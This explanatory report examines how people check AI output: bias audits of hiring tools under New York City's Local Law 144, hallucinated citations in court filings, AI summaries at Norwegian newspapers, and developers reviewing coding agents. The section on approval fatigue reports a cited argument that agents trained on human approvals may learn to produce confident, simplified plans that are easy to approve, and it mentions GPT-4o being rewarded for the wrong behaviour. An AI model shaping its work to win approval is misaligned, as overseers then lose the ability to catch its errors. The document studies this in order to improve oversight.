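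The ratio does not account for the size of the groups. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten interviews more than 10% of the time. With 1,000 in each group and the same interview rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference. A large employer can also pass while treating one group worse. If it interviews 30% of 10,000 people in one group and 27% of 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.9, but the second group gets 300 fewer interviews. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws, has itself called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

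Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate a tool but doesn't prove bias. Investigators still have to read individual files to find out why the rates differ. Case-by-case review is also better for correcting a misread résumé, because a recruiter can fix the error before the applicant loses the interview, while an annual audit may come months too late.

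### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to check the aggregate results. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

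An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio, as in the example above. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

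The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer can therefore argue that its tool is exempt because recruiters treat the output as one factor among several. This gap is serious because the Washington participants who called the AI's advice unimportant often followed it anyway. Human review may therefore exempt an employer from an audit that could reveal bias the reviewers failed to correct.

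When an audit does take place, it may not cover the reviewers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An audit of the tool alone can't show whether recruiters reduce its bias, copy it or add their own.

### How many employers comply

Nobody knows what share of covered employers comply. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The organisations included about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, often with some automated screening, according to an industry report. The other companies have not necessarily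 broken the law, since some may have concluded that it doesn't cover their tools. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. An audit compares many groups, some of them small, so one low ratio may be due to chance.

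Missing data may matter more, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an audit reports that a tool selected 30 of 100 people in one group and 27 of 100 in another, a ratio of 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 people of unknown race who all belonged to the second group, that group's true rate would be 27/120, or 22.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Under similar worst-case assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% would be.

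Employers may also publish an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool, so the audit can include few or none of their own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Some auditors generated random scores for invented applicants, which do not measure how the tool treats real ones.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP caught about 6% of them.

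DCWP also relied on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Applicants are also poorly placed to complain about bias because they see only their own rejections. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

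### The federal government turns against the guideline in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and agencies have used for nearly 50 years. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race because they could be held liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent.

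The worry has some basis, because the employer in the example could reach a ratio of 0.8 by interviewing four more people from group B because of their race, without correcting the tool. But the guidelines let employers justify unequal results by showing that a selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer that uses the ratio to find and remove a faulty criterion doesn't need to favour anyone.

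The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) still advises employers to keep monitoring their results, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Title VII itself provides for that liability, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

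In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their staff. Local Law 144 takes its categories from one of these reports, so the city may have to define its own.

Private lawsuits continue. In June a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

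### Would people be fairer without AI?

Employers can reply that people discriminate too. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Participants in Wilson's study chose evenly across races without AI, but people may be more careful in a study than at work, especially when the résumés make race conspicuous. A mildly biased tool could still discriminate less than a strongly biased manager. In the European experiment, the AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

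In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan compared language models with human employers more directly. They gave 14 models paired résumés and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. They reported a racial gap larger than the 1.6 percentage points that an earlier field experiment measured at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Models that favoured white names also tended to favour men's names. This is evidence against letting these models screen applicants alone, but it doesn't show what happens when recruiters review their recommendations.

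To test whether AI recommendations reviewed by recruiters are fairer, a large employer could randomly assign similar vacancies to recruiters working alone, recruiters with AI recommendations, or the AI alone, and compare the interview rates of each demographic group. Adding pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name would help separate bias from differences in qualifications. The employer should also record how well the people it hires perform, since choosing applicants at random would also equalise interview rates.

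The trial would have to be large. If employers interview about a quarter of applicants, measuring the gap between two groups to within one percentage point takes about

n = 2 × 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01² ≈ 14,400

applications from each group under each arrangement. Few employers could run such a trial alone, but a software company could run it across many of them. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, according to Gao and colleagues.

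## Invented citations in court filings, and AI summaries in Norwegian newsrooms

Courts and newspapers rely on named people to check a text before it is filed or published. A lawyer signs each brief, and a reporter and an editor are responsible for each article. Since 2023, hundreds of American lawyers have still filed briefs containing cases, quotations or rules of law that a generative model invented. At the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende, reporters check AI summaries of their own articles in a couple of minutes at most, and an editor there says the summaries "almost never" contain hallucinations.

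### From one New York brief to 2,334 decisions

The first case to attract wide attention was Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawsuit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after the other side reported that the decisions did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", he wrote. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts have begun quoting the line to other lawyers.

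Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) counted 87 in his public database that May. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 by the end of December, with about 90% of the decisions dating from 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that the database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gave a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

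New decisions seem to be getting rarer. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. This is plausible, but the recent figures are incomplete. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions dated from earlier quarters. Courts can also take months to rule on a faulty brief, so the latest decisions partly reflect how people used AI earlier in the year.

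The number of entries involving American lawyers still rose each year. Vaquill counted 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October.

### What the database leaves out

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unproved. It leaves out accusations that no court took up and fake citations unrelated to AI. An error is included only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin can find the ruling.

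The last condition excludes many state cases, because trial court decisions often never reach a searchable database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's figures with those of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, which attach a warning to such decisions. In early June, Charlotin had about 720 federal decisions, Lexis had 673 and Westlaw had 645. For state courts, the counts were about 340, 216 and 152. The counts differ much more for state courts, where Americans file most of their lawsuits.

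People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%. Of the 587 that involve lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment, typically about $3,000. Many of the others record only a warning.

None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. American courts handle millions of cases a year, so this is fair for the errors that judges have written about. The number of unnoticed errors could be much larger.

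### Mostly small firms

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined the 114 American decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's list as of October 2025. The filings came from 129 separate firms or offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers working alone and 51 were firms with two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

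Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices and did not compare their share of the errors with their share of all filings, so we can't conclude that small firms are more careless. A lawyer who works alone has less time and nobody to check the citations, but two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers each, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, were also among the 129.

Only 34 of the decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, but six involved Westlaw tools and three involved Lexis tools, which are made for lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Newer versions may do better, but a firm that bans ChatGPT and trusts every other tool would still risk filing invented citations.

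Lawyers can also be wrong about what a tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. Nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. A lawyer with that belief may be less likely to look up the cases than one who knows that nobody has checked the draft.

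### A Delaware brief, from drafting to sanction

In Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the lawyer who signed the faulty brief chaired the AI subcommittee at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and condense his arguments. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the cases himself.

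Five days later, the other side's lawyers responded that they had found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented rules of law, according to the judge's order of 1 July (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). The day after that response, the signing lawyer admitted that he had used AI and had not verified the citations, and he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the invented passages but kept the false account of the law.

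For example, the corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil for the idea that people who run companies almost always have a financial stake in them. Perconti is a real case, but it is about spending company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. The lawyer nevertheless insisted that his authorities "are real" and complained that his opponents should have spoken to him before telling the court. Will answered that there was "nothing to negotiate" about false citations. She also ruled that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check citations to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program.

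In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. The firm's written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Sparing the firm seems fair, since its managers cannot reread every brief. But the policy did not work here, and the lawyer who failed to follow it was helping to run the firm's AI training.

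The opposing lawyers found the errors. They had to read the cited cases to answer the argument, and they stood to gain from every mistake. Few other kinds of AI output get such a motivated reader. However, opposing lawyers see a brief only after it is filed, and they charge their client for the time. If the other side has no lawyer, there may be no such reader. The errors do not seem to have decided this dispute, since the clients of the lawyer who filed the brief won on other grounds that a magistrate had already accepted.

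### The orders that two judges withdrew

Hallucinations have also appeared in court orders. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants, among other mistakes. The committee's chairman had asked both judges for an explanation.

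Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) summarises their replies. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting order quoted passages that did not exist. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and the order referred to people and allegations that had nothing to do with the case.

Both judges said that the drafts had skipped their usual review. Wingate's chambers normally review a draft in several stages, but this one "should have never been docketed", he wrote in a letter cited in ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals called the release "human error", according to Reuters (2025). Yet The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the final rulings. No one can say whether the usual review would have caught the errors. By Baum and Laux's proposed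 test, though, the usual reviewers were not in the loop, because the orders went out without them.

### What courts now require

Judges rely mainly on a duty much older than generative AI. Under Rule 11 of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which resembles the federal rule of the same number, anyone who signs a brief certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its arguments. Signers can use AI without breaching the rule, but they usually breach it if they file the output without reading it.

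Some courts have added verification requirements. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, considered requiring a certificate about AI with all filings but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West, required one from a single firm for two years after suspending two of its lawyers for six months. In one Utah case on Charlotin's list, a federal court ordered the lawyers to read the authorities they had cited and to certify within 30 days that they had done so.

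A certificate adds little for lawyers, who already make the same promise when they sign a filing. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's faults and then cite an invented case anyway. But a rule like Florida's could do more for people without a lawyer, who make up most of the American entries and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They would learn what to check from a form they had to complete before filing.

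"Accurately cited" could mean only that the case name, court and page number are right, or it could also mean that the case supports the argument. The second reading would be better, because the Delaware brief could have passed much of a check based on the first.

Courts have been more consistent about how lawyers should behave once someone finds an error. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a smaller penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in Delaware's federal court, declined to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review but understood how serious the mistake was. A Florida appeals court fined an unapologetic lawyer whose filings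 contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

Leniency towards honest lawyers makes sense, because a quick admission saves everyone else time. Courts can also be lenient with lawyers who had little chance to check a filing. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Courts that require a local lawyer's signature presumably expect that lawyer to have checked the filing, which is hardly possible when it arrives minutes before the deadline.

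The fines alone may be too small to change anyone's habits. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and skips ten hours of reading avoids $3,000 worth of work, about the median payment, and pays only if someone notices. Publicity and the risk of losing a licence probably deter lawyers more. Payments to opponents can be much larger. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

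Courts get no compensation for the time they spend dealing with invented citations. Bloomberg Government quotes a Texas judge with one of the country's busiest dockets who had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In New York, magistrate judge Lee Dunst found five invented cases in a motion and then had to research the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural question.

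### What a citation checker can find

Software can do the easiest part of this work. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation that employs Hicks, runs CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. Anyone can enter a citation there to see whether the case exists. A second service checks all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. A court could run this check on every brief as it arrives, without waiting for the other side to notice a fake.

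A flagged citation may belong to a real case that the collection lacks, so someone has to look it up elsewhere. An unflagged citation may also be fake. Lexis has found invented case names attached to the citation numbers of real, unrelated cases. A program that compares only the numbers would accept these, but a person who opened the case would immediately see that the name was wrong.

Legal databases can also pick up fake cases. Castel attached one of the cases ChatGPT made up, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his Mata opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis initially copied its full text into their databases and linked its citations, which pointed to other fake cases. They removed the text within a few days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited Varghese, in a case about disciplining a lawyer for AI hallucinations.

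Real cases with false descriptions are much harder to catch. As Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, such a case passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a decision is still good law, and a skim may show that it deals with a related subject. A reviewer has to read the decision closely and compare it with the sentence in the brief. Hicks also describes errors that no citation check could reveal, such as conceding a point the client did not need to give up. To notice that, a reviewer has to know the client's case.

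Most entries in the database involve invented cases, but this may be because they are easier to find. Of 50 entries dated 3 to 15 December 2025 in an earlier copy of Charlotin's list, 41 include at least one invented authority, eight include only false quotations or misdescriptions, and one does not specify the error. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of figures that the rules excluded. If judges and opponents caught 82% of filings with invented cases and 31% of those with only misquoted or misdescribed ones, the 41 and eight entries would represent about 50 and 26 faulty filings. The true rates are unknown, but if invented cases are easier to detect, misquoted and misdescribed cases will look rarer in the database than they are.

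Better software may widen the gap, because when lawyers check every citation automatically, fewer invented cases will reach a judge but misdescribed ones will still get through. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit already observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Part of the fall in Charlotin's figures could therefore mean that AI errors have become harder to see, though his figures can't be used to tell how large that part is.

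### AI summaries at VG and Bergens Tidende

Newspapers depend more on checks before publication because they have no opponent who reads every article in search of mistakes. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations how much time these checks take. Trattner directs a research centre at the University of Bergen that two of them, Schibsted Media and Bergens Tidende, help to fund. He was preparing a grant application with the third, a small local paper. He discloses these ties and adds that none of the organisations had measured the time, so the figures are editors' estimates.

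VG, Norway's largest newspaper and part of Schibsted, publishes about 200 articles a day and has an AI model suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

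If the same rate applied at VG alone, the second model would reject about 33 suggestions a day, assuming one per article. This order makes sense, because a computer's time costs much less than a journalist's. But some of the rejected suggestions may have been fine, and the rejection rate doesn't show how many bad ones passed.

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily that Schibsted also owns, does not currently let AI write its articles. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

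Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the model has missed what the reporter considers the main point. He wrote that hallucinations almost never occur, and that there is no known case of the paper publishing a critical mistake this way. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but she meant AI-generated content in general. The AI Act also gives publishers in the EU a legal reason to review such text, because it exempts reviewed text from a labelling duty.

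### When a check costs less than the work

Using AI saves time only if checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the work without it. If c is the time for a check, q the share of outputs that need fixing, f the time for a fix and w the time to do the work by hand, this means

c + qf < w.

On Vold's least favourable figures, a reporter takes two minutes to check an AI summary and three minutes to write one by hand. If one AI summary in ten needs a fix, and a fix takes five minutes, as long as the slowest handwritten summary, the AI route takes an average of 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 minutes, which still saves half a minute. If a check takes a few seconds and writing a summary takes five minutes, the AI route saves more than four minutes.

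Counting the editor's time could change the result, but only if the editor reads AI summaries and would not have read handwritten ones. In the least favourable case, an AI summary then takes up to 4.5 minutes, longer than the three minutes needed to write one by hand. Trattner's conclusion that checking takes less time than writing therefore holds for reporters, but may not always hold for the whole newsroom. Even the reporters' saving is modest. If they save about four minutes per story on 20 stories a day, that is roughly 80 minutes between them.

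The reporter can check the summary quickly because they have just researched and written the story. They know what the minister said and which fact matters most, so they can compare the summary with what they remember. A lawyer who wrote a brief after reading 30 cases would be in a similar position, but one who got the brief from a model would still have to read the cases. If looking up a citation takes one minute and reading a case takes 20, confirming that all 30 cases exist takes half an hour, but finding out whether they support the argument takes ten hours. The lawyer would have to do that reading with a brief that already looks finished, and would lose most of the time the model was supposed to save.

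The type of task matters too. A model has fewer opportunities to invent things when it writes a short summary of a finished article than when it does legal research, because the article contains the facts it needs. Trattner acknowledges that he cannot tell whether the model makes fewer mistakes in summaries or the reporters are better at spotting them. The Delaware case hints that the reviewer's knowledge matters even for a simple task. The lawyer used AI partly to condense his arguments, much as Bergens Tidende uses it to summarize articles, but he said he had not verified the citations.

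A reporter who knows the story may not notice that a sentence would confuse a reader who doesn't. This is a good reason to keep the editor's check, even if it uses up part of the saving.

### Time lost to correcting AI work

Office workers report losing much more time to poor AI work than the Norwegian editors do. In a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, correcting and redoing AI's work took up nearly 40% of the time it saved. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp asked 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece.

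People in the Workday survey still kept about 60% of the time they had saved, so the figure is less discouraging than it sounds. The BetterUp figure covers only bad work, so it can't be applied to the average AI-written document. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, as Vold's figures do, and cover longer texts than a newspaper summary.

Trattner attributes the contrast to who does the checking. In an office, the checker often had no part in the work and must first work out the correct answer. A manager who receives a 20-page market analysis from a colleague has to look up the figures, guess which assumptions came from the model, and ask questions that the colleague may be unable to answer. The colleague saves an afternoon, but the manager loses two hours. Fake citations shift work in the same way, from the lawyer who skips the reading to opponents and judges. An organisation that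 measures only drafting speed will count the time the colleague saved but not the time the manager lost.

### A news site that invented its experts

If the Norwegian checks work because reporters know their stories, they should fail where nobody knows the story. The website News-USA Today fits this prediction. In two months of 2026, it quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation. The EFF's Josh Richman exposed the fabrications in June, in a post under Techdirt's *hallucinations* tag. A reporter who had interviewed an expert would know whether the expert was real, and the EFF could tell at once because it knows its own staff.

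This example, however, may show only what happens without a check. News-USA Today describes itself as a publisher of accurate journalism, but it has little in common with an established newspaper, and Richman's post does not establish whether anyone read the articles before they appeared. The two federal judges are a closer comparison, because their chambers had a serious review process that the drafts bypassed. The same could happen at a newspaper on a busy evening if a reporter approved a summary without opening it.

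A better test would look for mistakes that reporters miss in summaries of their own stories. Bergens Tidende's clean record is encouraging but doesn't show that reporters catch every mistake, because a paper learns of a published one only if a reader or someone in the story complains. The paper could plant errors in summaries and measure how many its reporters catch. At 15 summaries a day, it could plant 50 errors over three months and still alter fewer than one summary in 25.

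## AI-written code and research papers that outgrow their reviewers

Reporters at Bergens Tidende can check every AI summary because the paper publishes at most 20 of its own stories a day. Software engineers often have far more AI output to check. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

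Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague could review 400 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's code would take 15 minutes, or more than 11 hours at 45 times the volume. More code isn't necessarily more useful, and Anthropic's two figures don't show how much of it people read, but a team could hardly read that much code as closely as before.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier.

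### What developers check and what they skip

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used coding agents every day and 13 had programmed for at least seven years, so they probably knew better than most users what can go wrong.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others worked out a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One of them had learned to do this after agents left to work alone produced a "hodgepodge" of inconsistent technical decisions.

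The developers rarely watched an agent at work, probably because small tasks finish quickly. Instead, they noticed signs of a problem, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Afterwards, the developers compared the old and new versions of each file, ran tests or asked another language model to judge the result. How closely they checked the code depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

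Reading an agent's code takes longer than reading one's own. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a font-size change. An agent that fixes one fault may also alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again. If each review takes 30 minutes and the agent needs four attempts, the developer spends two hours reviewing.

To save time, the developers used four shortcuts.

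| Shortcut | How an error can get through |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code works | The tests may not cover the faulty case |
| Skim the code or the agent's summary of it | A wrong detail can look normal, and the summary can be inaccurate |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar language or library | The developer may not recognise a mistake |

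One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but reading every line helps little when the reviewer can't tell good code from bad.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to follow, not as laziness. This is fair, but the study relied on developers' own accounts and did not count the errors that got through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would give them more to watch and more to review at the end.

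### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of the work, its user practises less and knows less about the details. The user then becomes worse at noticing mistakes and approves actions more readily. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the first part of this argument in 1983, when she pointed out that automation leaves people out of practice for the rare emergencies in which they have to take over.

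If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do serious damage, the user will see 999 harmless requests and one harmful one in a five-day week. Because of approval fatigue, they will probably approve the harmful one too. If only ten requests a day involve something hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, the agent could ask only about those. The harmful request would then be one of 50, provided the company had classified the actions correctly.

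Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older forms of automation, which found that people who stop taking an active part lose track of the situation. They also cite coding-agent users who have described approving actions as "stultifying", and a study in which brain recordings showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

This evidence supports only part of the claim. The essay study examined writing, not checking, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that anyone lost a skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that followed reviewers of AI agents for months and found that they caught fewer errors. It also matters whether people are using AI or examining its work. A programmer who reads an agent's code carefully may learn from it, while one who only clicks "approve" probably won't.

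Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential", and the argument for it is based on incentives. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 makes the loop plausible, since it showed that users' approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but it didn't show that tired reviewers were to blame.

Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is a good reason not to wait for people to adapt, but it doesn't show that they won't.

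They recommend that organisations group related changes into one review, rotate reviewers between tasks, schedule breaks, remove targets that reward reviewers for speed, and have people regularly do the work without AI. Most of these measures require few resources, but a company whose engineers contribute 45 times as much code as they did in 2024 would lose a lot of output for each day of practice without AI.

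Organisations could also track how long each review takes and how often reviewers reject the agent's work. A drop in both may mean reviewers are tired or the agent has improved, and planting errors for reviewers to catch would help distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance.

### How a backlog grows

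Even reviewers who stay alert and skilled can check only so much in a day. If they can handle 100 items a day and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 50 working days, 1,000 items are waiting and a new one waits ten days for review. The backlog will keep growing unless reviewers shorten their checks, skip some items or accept fewer.

With eight hours of reviewing time a day, reviewers could spend four minutes on each item instead of 4.8, or leave one item in six unread. Either way, more errors would get through, because reviewers catch fewer errors when they hurry and none in the items they skip.

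*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that when patent examiners won promotions that gave them fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Patent offices may soon have to review applications even faster. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

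Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito describes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewing time available. If the total load V × L grows by a fraction g each year, an organisation that multiplies its capacity by k and then keeps it fixed gains

ln k / ln(1 + g) years.

arXiv's submissions grew by about 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024, and by about 40% a year over the next two years. At the earlier rate, doubling the number of moderators would have bought about seven and a half years. At the recent rate, it would buy two.

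The formula assumes that the load keeps growing at the same rate, which can't continue forever. Capacity could also grow by a percentage each year if software took over more of the checking, and Naito shows that the load would then outgrow capacity only if its growth rate were higher. But the calculation is a fair warning for an organisation that relies on hiring people.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

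arXiv's volunteer moderators check whether a submission belongs on the site and meets basic scholarly standards. They do not referee it as a journal would. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

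The aim was to share moderators' time more fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a 404 Media article (Gault, 2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

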